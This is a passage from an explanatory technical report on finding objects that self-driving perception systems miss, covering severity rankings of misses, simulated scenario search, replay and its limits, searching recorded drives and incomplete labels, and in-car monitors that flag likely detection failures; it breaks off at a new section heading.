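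Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second doesn't detect a stopped vehicle until it is 40 metres away. With the 0.3-second reaction time that Kaul and colleagues use, the car travels 6 metres before it brakes. To stop in the remaining 34 metres, it must decelerate at 20² / (2 × 34), or 5.9 metres per second squared. If it had detected the vehicle at 60 metres, it would have needed only 3.7. The researchers call a miss critical when the required deceleration is at least 4 and imminent when it is above 6, so detecting the vehicle 20 metres later makes this miss critical and almost imminent.

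The measure is slightly too lenient at short range because R is measured to the centre of the object. If two cars 4.5 metres long have their centres 40 metres apart, the gap between their bumpers is 35.5 metres. Using that gap raises the required braking to 6.8 metres per second squared, which makes the same miss count as imminent.

The researchers score each phantom by multiplying the average braking it would call for by how long it lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One phantom that called for gentle braking of 1.46 metres per second squared over 12 seconds scored 17.5 metres per second. Another that called for 6.4 metres per second squared over a second and a half scored 9.5. The ranking therefore penalises persistence more than sudden braking, although sudden braking may be more dangerous when another vehicle is following closely. The score also doesn't predict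 how much speed a car would actually lose, since the worst phantom scored 200 metres per second, or about 450 mph, which is faster than any car on the road.

Across two datasets and three perception systems, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the chosen thresholds, so a system with more errors can be less dangerous than one with fewer. The ranking also identified misses that a simpler measure, time to collision at constant speed, would have overlooked. Of 3,237 missed objects that required braking above 3 metres per second squared, 42% were never less than two seconds from a collision by that measure.

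Many of the errors rated critical are harmless, because Kaul and colleagues scored any object that could conceivably reach the vehicle, without checking lanes or road edges. On the nuScenes dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that they rated critical were outside the vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. The three systems missed 10,671 cars in total, 2,379 of them critical, so perhaps 240, or about 2% of the total, were both critical and in the vehicle's path. They recommend using the scores to choose which errors to examine first, not to prove that a system is safe.

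### Searching for scenarios that fail

A ranking like this covers only situations that someone has recorded. Simulators can create new ones, but there are too many to test every one. If five features of a scenario, such as the speed of another car and the moment it changes lanes, can each take ten values, there are 100,000 combinations. At 30 seconds each, running them one after another would take almost five weeks.

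Search programs concentrate on the combinations that seem most likely to end in a collision. A typical program runs a batch of random scenarios and scores each by how close the car came to hitting something. It keeps the most dangerous ones, alters or combines them to make a new batch, and repeats. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) first looks for situations in which vehicles get in each other's way, then alters these until they end in a collision. It tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Running several simulators at once also speeds up the search. With *Drivora* (2026), a tool for such searches, the number of scenarios tested in a given time grew almost in proportion to the number of simulators.

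*Txt2Sce* (2025) builds each simulated scene from a written report rather than at random, then adds vehicles or changes what they do. In tests of Autoware, 62.5% of the collisions happened in scenes with two other vehicles, although there were only about half as many of these as scenes with one. If the remaining collisions all happened in scenes with one other vehicle, a collision was about 3.3 times as likely in a scene with two. Autoware also sometimes failed to set off, and in 91.5% of those cases *Txt2Sce* had placed an extra vehicle directly in front of or behind the car. Autoware probably treated the nearby vehicle as a collision risk, which is a false alarm rather than a miss.

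These percentages describe the scenes that the program generated, so they can't be converted into a risk per mile. A search can also find only the failures that its score rewards. If the score is the distance to the nearest vehicle, the program won't select for scenes in which the car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement. And if the simulator gives the planner a perfect object list, the search can't find a missed object.

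### Changes that should make no difference

A test program needs the correct answer to recognise a miss automatically. Metamorphic testing avoids much of the labelling needed to supply those answers. The program makes two versions of a scene that differ in a known way, runs the software on both, and checks whether the results are related as expected.

*Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) applies this to perception systems that combine lidar data from several vehicles. The method inserts an object into the data or deletes one. The system should detect an inserted object and stop reporting a deleted one, and its correct detections of everything else should stay the same. Nobody has to label an inserted object, because the program sets its position.

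Other tests check how the car drives. According to *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), a car that is avoiding an obstacle should keep the same steering when the test adds other road users, and should slow down when day turns to night or sunshine to rain. Such rules can be wrong, for example when the added road user is standing where the car was about to swerve and the steering ought to change. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a vision-language model to describe the weather, road and nearby objects, then searches a database for a rule that fits the scene.

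The program must also allow for small differences. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) sets a separate margin for each kind of image change. Without a margin, a test would report failures that hardly matter. For example, PlanT 2.0's plan shifted slightly when Lusvarghi and Gozalvez merely reordered its object list. Using their cutoff of 2.0 metres per second as the margin would leave very few of these reports, but the test would also miss a car that wrongly sped up by 1.9 metres per second.

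A detector can pass a consistency test and still be wrong. If it misses a ladder both by day and by night, its two answers match and it passes. Inserting a ladder would reveal the failure, but only if the testers had thought to try ladders.

### Running new software on an old drive

After an incident, if the car saved its raw sensor data, engineers can replay the drive through the same software version and save results the car did not keep, such as the detections it discarded. They can also replay it through a newer version to see whether a fix works.

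Replay can also help establish the cause of a collision. If a car hit a ladder that was missing from its object list, an engineer can add the ladder to the list and rerun the planner. If the planner now brakes in time, the miss is enough to explain the collision. If it still doesn't, repairing the detector alone would not have prevented the collision.

A recording contains only what the sensors measured from the path the car actually took. *Vehicle Automation Report*, by the NTSB investigator Ensar Becic, describes a test in which Uber ran the Tempe sensor data through its later software. The fixed path limits what Uber could learn from that test. Suppose the new software had braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, for the last four seconds before the original impact. The car would have been 1 metre behind its recorded position after one second, 4 metres after two seconds, and 16 metres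 after four. By then the recorded lidar data would show the woman right in front of the bumper, when she should have been 16 metres further away.

The strongest part of Uber's result is therefore that the new software recognised her as a pedestrian, because it used data recorded before the new software would have made the car drive much differently. Only a simulation can show what would have happened after the car braked. *Cam2Sim* (2026), a tool that rebuilds recorded drives, separates these two uses into different modes. In one, the car follows its recorded path so engineers can compare the rebuilt images with the originals, and in the other, the software under test steers.

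Other road users cause the same problem. In a simple replay they repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, so a driver who followed at a safe distance in the recording will hit the car if it now slows down. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect by running four end-to-end planners in scenes rebuilt from recordings. When the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, 39% to 47% of the runs ended in a collision. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, and 98% of those were rear-end collisions.

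Li and colleagues then let the other vehicles brake when something blocked their way. Over 656 pairs of runs, the number of runs with a collision that was not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9, while the number with a collision that was its fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough to be chance. A company that relied on simple replay might therefore reject a good fix because the simulated traffic kept hitting the car from behind. The researchers have not tested whether their reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

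A single successful rerun is also weak evidence. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that simulators can give different outcomes when engineers repeat the same run. In *AETHER*, whether a run ended in a collision changed in at least 5% of identical reruns.

### Rebuilding the scene from a recording

Recent simulators turn the recording into a three-dimensional model so that they can give the driving software the sensor data it would have received from a new position. Many use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a large number of small, blurred, partly transparent blobs. A program adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes and colours until images of the model match the recorded ones. It can then produce images from nearby positions that the cameras never occupied. *AETHER* also produces lidar data from the same blobs, so objects appear in the same places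 in the camera and lidar data.

A model built from a recorded drive is poor wherever the recording is incomplete. If the recording car only drove behind a van, it never recorded the van's front, so the program has to make up the front when the simulated van turns around. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) generate a complete vehicle from a single recorded image, using a model trained on photographs of thousands of other vehicles. They compared this with an earlier method in 54 simulated encounters, keeping the other vehicle's movements the same. The planner avoided a collision in 12 encounters with the earlier method and in 34 with the new one.

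The appearance of one vehicle thus decided the outcome of many of these tests. Fewer collisions alone do not show that the new images are more realistic, because nobody knows how the planner would have handled the same encounters on a real road. But the generated vehicles also scored closer to real ones on measures of image quality, so the simulator probably caused some of the earlier collisions.

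A faulty model may also contain objects that were never there. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which rebuilds roadworks from dashcam videos, checks for these by driving a simulated car along the real car's path. If the simulated car hits something, the model is probably wrong, because the real car got through. Leaving out an object, such as a traffic cone, is a more serious error for research into missed objects, but this check won't reveal it because the omission doesn't cause a collision.

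### How far the simulated sensors are from real ones

Engineers can measure the remaining gap between simulation and reality by running the same software on real data and on a simulated copy of it. *SaLF* (2025) did this for 187 highway recordings, comparing the detected objects, their predicted movements and the car's planned position five seconds later. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for two planners, UniAD and VAD. The scores below measure how well each planner detected objects, on a scale from 0 to 1.

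| Images | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.380 | 0.202 |
| Simulated, from the recorded path | 0.265 | 0.170 |
| Simulated, from 3 metres to the side | 0.242 | 0.149 |

*AETHER* had the best scores of the seven simulation methods compared, but UniAD still scored 30% lower on simulated images than on real ones, even when the car stayed on its recorded path. If UniAD misses a pedestrian in a simulated scene, the simulator may therefore be the cause.

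Li and colleagues mark each moment of a run as trusted or not, depending on how far the car has strayed from the recorded path and how much it has turned. Moments count as trusted while the planner keeps at least 90% of the detection score it gets on simulated images from the recorded path. Of the collisions that were the planner's fault, 64% happened at trusted moments. However, a moment can count as trusted even when UniAD is 3 metres off the recorded path and scores 36% below its result on real images. Before blaming the software for a miss, an engineer would have to check that it detects the same object in the real recording and in a simulated copy from the same position.

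Older simulators that draw the whole scene by computer can differ much more from reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared their camera images with real ones on a scale where 1 means identical. Pure simulation scored 0.21, and a mixture of real and simulated elements scored 0.93. Simulated lidar distances were off by 11 centimetres on average and by more than a metre at worst. The typical operating range in these tests was only 40 to 120 centimetres, so the figures may not apply to a full-sized car on a road.

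*DriveE2E* (2025) points out that detection also gets worse when a network trained on one car's sensors runs on data from a car with different sensors. If a company changes its cameras or lidar, its old incident recordings may therefore no longer be a fair test of its new software.

Replay also requires an incident to start from. When a vehicle misses an object but nobody is hurt, nothing may distinguish that recording from thousands of uneventful ones.

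## Searching recorded drives for objects the software missed

A miss that hurts nobody is worth finding because the same miss may hurt someone next time. A company could look for misses by having people label every object in every recorded drive and comparing their labels with the car's object list, but the labelling would take too long to be practical. Labelling one image takes between 5 and 90 minutes, according to *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021). Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of driving for one project. Labelling one camera image for every 10 metres of that driving, at 5 minutes each, would take about 86 million hours, or a year's work for about 43,000 people.

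A missed object also leaves no entry to search for. A query for every pedestrian within 10 metres of the car returns only the pedestrians that the software detected. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched for rare situations, such as debris in the road or cyclists losing control. The filters relied heavily on objects, tracks and predictions that software had already produced, so a filter for pedestrians could not have found one that the labelling software had missed. The filters selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total, and reviewers kept about 30% of that. Waymo also used Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, to search for particular unusual objects, but someone had to choose which objects to search for.

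*Failing to Learn* (2017) points out that test drivers notice many false alarms because the car stops or swerves for nothing. Finding a missed object requires evidence from another source, such as a different moment in the drive, another sensor, a better model or a person.

### Gaps in a track

If a detector reports a cyclist in frames 1 to 6 and again in frames 9 to 20, it probably missed her in frames 7 and 8. A program can search a log for such gaps, and for tracks that end suddenly, without human labels. The method in *False Negative Reduction in Video Instance Segmentation using Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) follows a lost object for at most one second, or ten frames. It also checks whether something is blocking the view of the object, since the detector has not failed if the cyclist is behind a van.

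These checks work badly for the persistent misses that Motro and Ghosh described. If a detector finds each object in 70% of frames, and its misses are independent from frame to frame, it will miss 97% of the objects at least once in ten frames, leaving many gaps for the checks to find. There are no such gaps when the detector misses the same 30% of objects in every frame.

### Detectors that disagree

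When one sensor's detector reports an object and another's does not, either the second has missed it or the first has raised a false alarm, and a person can check the recording to find out which. In 2021 Tesla's engineers used more than 200 triggers to collect examples for a new camera-based system, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don’t need lidar* (2021). Some triggers responded to disagreement between cameras, or between a camera and the radar. Others picked out difficult scenes, such as tunnel entrances. The resulting dataset had six billion labelled objects in a million 10-second videos, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

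Comparing two detectors can reveal an object that one of them missed, but not an object that both missed. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes. Both found 37.8% of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4%, only the camera detector found 8.6%, and neither found 31.2%. The lidar detector therefore missed 39.8% of the objects, and comparing it with the camera detector would have revealed only about a fifth of those misses.

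These shares are high partly because the researchers included distant and half-hidden objects and counted badly placed boxes as misses. Within 10 metres of the car, both detectors missed only 5.2% of objects. Results also varied by type of object, with the camera detector alone finding 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks. Because Cao and colleagues started from labelled objects, their figures do not show how many disagreements would be false alarms, which would largely determine the reviewers' workload.

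Camera and lidar can fail together for physical reasons. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) notes that reflective and transparent surfaces cause problems for both. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults, such as frozen frames, that corrupt the data before the system combines it across sensors.

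Separately trained networks also tend to make the same mistakes. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks on simple image-recognition tasks, varying their training data, designs and starting values. The errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.6, where 0 would mean no linear relationship. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation but did not make the errors independent. The correlation may differ for driving detectors, but these results are a good reason not to assume it is zero.

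### Relabelling a drive with later frames

A car has to detect a person before it reaches her, but software that analyses the drive afterwards can also use later sensor data. The number of lidar points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so someone who returns 5 points at 60 metres should return about 80 at 15 metres. If the offline software finds her at 15 metres, it can follow her backwards through the recording and mark where she was when the car's own software reported nothing.

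*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system, built at Waymo. It starts with a large detector that combines five lidar scans and processes them at ten different rotations, which would take too much computing to do in the car. A tracker links the detections, and the software gathers all the lidar points that belong to each object and classifies the object as moving or stationary. A parked car gets one box for the whole drive, based on every view of it, while a moving car gets a new box in each frame.

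For vehicles, the system scored 84.5 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes, while the team's own single-scan detector scored 74.6. For pedestrians, the scores were 82.9 and 78.0. Three experienced people relabelled the vehicles in five of the drives and scored 86.5 on average, compared with 85.4 for the system on the same drives.

Part of the improvement came from placing boxes more accurately, not from finding more objects. The later steps refine only objects that the first detector found at some point in the drive, so they cannot recover a person it missed throughout. The system still missed some seated people and some largely hidden objects.

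### Deciding which candidates to check

Comparing a relabelled drive with the car's log can produce far more candidates than people can review. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system that ranks candidates for a related problem, finding objects that human labellers missed. Earlier checks used hand-written rules, for example that a box should not flicker or that three boxes should not overlap. Fixy instead learns from existing labels what sizes and speeds are normal for each type of object.

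Fixy runs a detector on the recording, links its detections into tracks and sets aside every track that a person has already labelled. It ranks the others by plausibility, because a steady track with a normal size and speed is probably a real object. In the researchers' example, a detector reports an unlabelled truck in two frames. The truck's volume has likelihood scores of 0.37 and 0.39 in those frames, and its speed has a score of 0.21. Fixy averages the logarithms:

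(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 = −1.17.

A track with a score closer to zero is more plausible and ranks higher.

The researchers checked one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects. Fixy had listed 18 of them among its ten highest-ranked candidates for each type of object. In a public dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, they found label errors in 32 of 46 scenes. About 69% of Fixy's top ten candidates there were real omissions, compared with 32% to 39% for the hand-written rules, depending on how the researchers ordered the results. In their own data, Fixy found a motorcycle that both the labellers and an internal audit had missed. It was close to the car and visible for less than a second.

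An engineer could use the same method to find objects the software missed by replacing the human labels with the car's object list. But a ranking that favours normal sizes and speeds would put a ladder across the lane, or a person crawling, near the bottom. Fixy can also reverse the ranking to look for implausible tracks, which helps find false detections, but the ladder would then be hard to pick out from them.

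More recent methods have not solved the ranking problem. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, tested three label-error finders on real errors, including missing objects, misplaced boxes and wrong types, whereas previous studies had often used artificial errors. None of the three did as well overall as ranking the unmatched detections by the detector's confidence. On KITTI, a widely used set of street images, this ranking found 62% of the errors, and 57% of its suggestions were correct. On Cityscapes, another set of street images, the figures were 44% and 28%. Checking every unmatched detection on KITTI would have found almost all the errors, but reviewers would have had to look at about 56 suggestions for each error. The comparison did not include Fixy.

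Reviewers can also start with the candidates that would have required the hardest braking, using the measure from Kaul and colleagues.

### Braking and takeovers

When a driver brakes for something the software missed, the braking also marks the place in the recording. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined 308 occasions when the driving system disengaged as the car was closing on a vehicle ahead. The driver braked first in 209 of them, pressed the accelerator first in 15 and only steered in 18. In the other 66, the driver made no input in the last two seconds before the system disengaged, or none at all. Saving a recording whenever the driver brakes would have captured about two-thirds of these events.

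A takeover doesn't reveal why the driver intervened. *DRARL* (2025), which uses disengagements from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, separates failures of the driving policy from takeovers with other causes, such as obstacles on the road. Someone improving the planner may have to filter out takeovers caused by unrecognised rubbish on the road, but someone searching for missed objects needs them.

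A robotaxi has no driver whose takeovers could reveal missed objects. Its hard braking can reveal objects it detected late, but not those it never detected, because it does not brake for them. Even in a car with a driver, the driver may not react to a missed object just outside the car's path.

### Running new software silently

A company can also run new software in cars already on the road, where it processes live sensor data without controlling the car. Engineers call this shadow mode. In 2021 Tesla compared a new network's output with the old network's output, the radar and the driver's behaviour, TechTalks reported. The team collected data and retrained the network seven times.

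*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) classes shadow mode as an error-based trigger, which saves data when behaviour differs from what was expected. Other triggers in the paper fire when a raw signal crosses a simple limit, or respond to the content of a scene. All of these triggers can run in the car, so the car can save a few useful seconds and discard the rest. Replay can test new software only on drives the company has kept, whereas shadow mode can cover every drive.

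People still have to review the results. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and the two versions disagree once in ten hours, the cars save 10,000 clips a day. At two minutes a clip, reviewing them takes about 333 hours a day. The company can reduce the work by saving only larger disagreements, but it will lose some of the subtler misses.

If the old and new versions learned from the same incomplete examples, both may miss the ladder, and then the car will save no data. Shadow mode also has the same limits as a simple replay, because the silent version cannot brake.

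### When the labels are incomplete

Engineers usually calculate a detector's miss rate by comparing its output with human labels, so they don't count a miss if the labellers also left out the object. Penquitt and colleagues measured how often labellers leave out objects by relabelling two sets of street images, KITTI and Cityscapes, and two sets of everyday photographs. Several people marked possible objects in each image, others drew boxes around them, and at least 11 people judged what each box contained.

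Penquitt and colleagues' new labels raised the number of labelled objects by 60% on KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348, and by 5.1% on Cityscapes. Experts then checked samples of the images and estimated that KITTI's original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects, and the new labels 11.6%. For Cityscapes, the shares were 11.1% and 3.8%. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), a smaller study of 97 KITTI images, added 430 boxes to the original 566 and removed 41.

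The KITTI figure overstates the original labellers' carelessness because it includes areas they had deliberately excluded. Most of the missing objects were also small. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall that annotators identified with high confidence, the researchers found only 961 omissions on KITTI, equal to 2.4% of the original labels. But many objects look small only because they are far away, and a fast car needs to detect those too.

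Suppose a detector misses 5% of the labelled objects and half of the unlabelled ones, which are mostly harder to see. If labels are missing for 11.1% of all objects, as on Cityscapes, the true miss rate is

0.889 × 5% + 0.111 × 50% = 10%.

The published miss rate would be half the real one. The test would also count correct detections of unlabelled objects as false alarms, which could lower the detector's score.

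Incomplete labels can also change which detector looks best. Penquitt and colleagues found the rankings largely stable across the four datasets, but KITTI was a clear exception. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 on those labels but 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which can search for objects named in text, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. The researchers suspect that the detectors trained on KITTI had become biased towards its original labels. Such a detector may have learned to ignore the same objects the labellers ignored.

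Automatic labels also miss some objects. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated dataset, labels a vehicle only if at least five lidar points hit it. The simulator provides every vehicle's position, so the researchers could check how many vehicles were labelled. The labels covered 99.9% of vehicles within about 20 metres, but only 72.0% of those between about 70 and 100 metres away. A test based on these labels would leave out many of the vehicles that a lidar detector is most likely to miss.

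### Estimating what two detectors both missed

A statistical method could estimate, without any labels, how many objects two detectors both missed. Biologists use it to count animals by catching, marking and recapturing them, and *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) applies it to two people searching the same literature for relevant papers.

As an illustration, suppose one detector finds 900 real objects in a drive, another finds 880, and 850 are on both lists. Together they have found 900 + 880 − 850, or 930 objects. The second detector found 850 of the first one's 900, or 94.4%. If the detectors fail independently, it should also have found about 94.4% of all the objects, so the estimated total is

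900 × 880 / 850 ≈ 932.

That suggests that only about two objects escaped both.

If there are also 50 people in dark clothing whom neither detector can find, the counts are still 900, 880 and 850 and the estimate is still 932, but the real total is about 982. The detectors have now missed 52 objects instead of 2, yet their lists are the same in both cases. The formula underestimates the total whenever the objects that one detector misses are also harder for the other to find.

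The table applies the formula to Cao and colleagues' results for real detectors, as percentages of the labelled objects at each distance.

| Distance from the car | Found by at least one detector | Estimated share missed by both | Actual share missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 94.8% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 80.3% | 5.6% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 64.8% | 6.9% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 41.7% | 3.7% | 58.3% |
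| All distances | 68.8% | 5.1% | 31.2% |

Overall, the detectors missed about six times as many objects as the formula predicts. Distance explains only part of this, because the estimates are also too low within each distance band. The estimate is least accurate for objects more than 50 metres away, where an engineer would most need it to be accurate. If nuScenes also lacks some labels, the actual shares in the last column may be too low.

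More elaborate versions have had mixed results. Kryda, Berk and colleagues obtained sensor reliabilities of the right order of magnitude in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* (2021). In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023), Kryda, Qiu and colleagues used Waymo's public data and came close to the true reliabilities with some settings but not others. Without labels, an engineer would struggle to tell which settings to trust. The simple formula is safer as a rough minimum, if reviewers have removed the false alarms and the detectors tend to fail on the same objects.

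### Objects that nothing registered

Suppose the ladder lies at the edge of an unlit lane, and the car passes without touching it. Too few laser pulses come back for any detector to recognise it, and the camera images are almost black. There is no track with a gap, the sensor outputs match, the offline model detects nothing, and nobody brakes. Every search therefore returns the same result for this recording as for one of an empty road.

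A better model may later recognise the ladder from those few points if the company has kept the raw data. But if the sensors recorded no trace of the ladder, the company can learn about it only from evidence outside the recording, such as a report from another driver who hit it.

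## Monitors that flag missed objects while the car is driving

A runtime monitor runs in the car alongside the main system and warns when that system is probably wrong. It can flag a missed object during the drive, while searching recorded drives can only help prevent later collisions. Both methods must find objects that have no entry in the object list, but the monitor has only a fraction of a second and cannot use later frames.

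A monitor has to infer that the detector has missed an object. It may learn which internal values the detector tends to produce when it misses something, or compare the detector's output with that of another network or sensor. It may also identify where an unseen object would change the car's behaviour and check those areas more carefully.

### Signs of a miss inside a lidar detector

TRIM, the monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues, uses internal values from an unmodified lidar detector, CenterPoint. Each layer of the detector produces many maps of the area around the car, called channels, that show where the network responded to a particular pattern. TRIM reduces each channel to five numbers: its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses an early layer with 128 channels and a middle layer with 256, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network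 takes these numbers for the current frame and the three before it, a span of 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector is missing an object.

The researchers trained the monitor on nuScenes drives in which people had labelled two frames a second. They counted a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user ahead, by the 3-metre rule described earlier. Of the 22,507 training frames, 3,040 were errors. They chose the monitor's settings using 140 other drives and tested it on another 150.

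The main score is the chance that the monitor rates a random error frame as more suspicious than a random good frame, so guessing scores 0.5. TRIM scored 0.704, and the same monitor given only the current frame scored 0.686. A simpler method, which measured how far each frame was from the most similar error-free training frames, scored 0.617.

One baseline treated a frame as suspect when the detector's highest confidence score in it was low. This baseline scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Frames with errors tend to contain more objects, so their highest confidence score is usually higher.

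To catch 90% of the error frames, TRIM also had to flag 64.2% of the good ones. At 95% it flagged 75.9% of the good ones, and at 99% no version could separate good frames from bad. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend it as a signal that takes little compute and can be combined with other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own. The final network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract and summarise the detector's values.

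### Signs of a miss inside a camera detector

*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) presents a similar monitor for two camera detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR. Earlier monitors of this kind mostly used the detector's last layer. LFA averages each channel at four depths in the network, and an attention mechanism learns how much weight to give each depth.

The label for each image is

y = 1 if at least one real object has no matching detection, and y = 0 otherwise.

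A detection matches a labelled object if it has the same type (vehicle or person) and its box overlaps the labelled box by at least 50%. The researchers trained each detector on one part of a dataset and the monitor on a second, then tested both on a third. They used KITTI's 7,481 labelled images and the larger BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light.

| Dataset and detector | Score, LFA | Score, last layer only | Error images not flagged, LFA | Error images not flagged, last layer only |
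|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912 | 0.891 | 21.0% | 6.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 0.793 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.805 | 0.774 | 13.2% | 33.3% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 0.697 | 3.1% | 4.2% |

These scores have the same meaning as TRIM's, but they don't show which monitor is better because the detectors, objects and matching rules differ. LFA scored better than the last-layer monitor at separating error images from good ones in all four tests. On KITTI with DETR, however, it missed more than three times as many error images as the last-layer monitor at the threshold the researchers used.

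LFA gave the most weight to the second of the four depths on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K. TRIM also worked best without the deepest layer its researchers tried. In a test on KITTI with Faster R-CNN, Keser and Knoll replaced the learned weights with a plain average. The score fell only from 0.842 to 0.820, but the share of error images not flagged rose from 19.9% to 27.8%.

### What a label for the whole frame hides

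An error label of 1 can mean that the detector missed a person directly ahead, a half-hidden car far away, or ten objects at once. It can also mean that the detector found an object but placed the box badly. Most such errors are probably harmless, judging by the ranking from Kaul and colleagues.

The label also does not show how long a miss has lasted. The tracker in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* loses a stopped car only at the ninth missed frame, but all nine frames would have the same label.

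Labelling whole frames also lets a monitor score well just by estimating how many objects are present. If a detector has a 2% chance of missing each object, independently of the others, it has a 33% chance of missing at least one in a frame with 20 objects. Neither study compares its monitor with a simple count of detected objects, so it is hard to tell how much of the scores comes from crowding. A monitor that relied on crowding would fail to flag a missed person on an otherwise almost empty road.

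A label of 0 can be wrong as well, because human labellers leave objects out. Keser and Knoll show two false alarms on KITTI images that contain unlabelled objects, and suggest that such alarms reveal gaps in the labels. But in both images the detector had found the unlabelled object, so the alarms were still false unless it had missed something else.

### A second network as a reference for missed people

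Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, narrowed the label to people. An image counts as unsafe if the detector, YOLOv8, misses at least one person. Their monitor compares YOLOv8's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose network that learned from unlabelled images. It converts each set of values into a list of 64 numbers, a and b, and measures the angle between them:

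s = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

s is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Training raises s for images in which YOLOv8 found everyone and lowers it for the others. Two random lists of 64 numbers are almost always nearly at right angles, so the researchers expect an image that either network handles poorly to produce a warning by default.

The researchers trained the monitor and set its threshold using 64,115 photographs of people from COCO, a collection of everyday images. They tested it on 2,693 others. Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in the test images. The researchers set the monitor to reject about 5% of the safe images. YOLOv8 had found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted.

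The share rose because the monitor rejected images in which YOLOv8 had missed people, not because it found anyone new. A car cannot skip a stretch of road in the same way. Even in the accepted images, YOLOv8 had missed 15.5% of the people, so the absence of a warning is only weak evidence that it has detected everyone.

Three methods that look for unfamiliar images, without learning from YOLOv8's mistakes, reached 65.1% to 65.5%. A monitor that used the labels but only DINO's values reached 69.1%. One that used both networks' values, but had an ordinary small network in place of the angle, reached 83.7%. Most of the gain therefore came from learning from both sets of values together, and very little came from the angle.

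The monitor was much less useful on unfamiliar images. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, it raised the average share from 29.1% to 34.2%. For bad weather, the kind most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images too, but its results contradict this.

### Why most warnings would be wrong

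Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the frames with a miss and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, and 1% of all frames contain a miss. Of 10,000 frames, 100 contain a miss and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495. The share of warnings that are right is

90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%.

At ten frames a second, the car would have about 1,780 false warnings an hour, or one every two seconds.

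Engineers can raise the monitor's threshold. If it then flags only 0.5% of good frames but also only 50% of the misses, about half of its warnings are right. Engineers therefore face the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed objects as when they set the detector's own threshold.

A monitor's errors, like a detector's, probably persist from one frame to the next, so waiting for three warnings in a row may help less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, false warnings would fall to about one in 8,000 good frames, and the monitor would still catch 73% of misses that lasted for three frames.

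The 90% and 5% in this example are optimistic for TRIM. At its 90% setting, about 20% of its warnings on the test drives would be right, compared with the 15% of all frames that were errors. If only 1% of frames were errors and TRIM's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1.4% of its warnings would be right.

The last-layer monitor in Keser and Knoll's comparison may come close to the example's 15% when misses are rare. It flagged 94% of the KITTI images in which DETR missed something. The published F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right. If that score refers to error images, about 96% of the monitor's warnings were right. But these figures fit its overall score only if it also flagged at least 5% of the good images and about 60% or more of the test images were errors. If it flagged images at the same rates on a road where 1% of frames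 contain a miss, at most 15% of its warnings would be right. This estimate is uncertain because Keser and Knoll describe DETR's error images as relatively few, which does not fit their scores.

### Asking the planner where to look again

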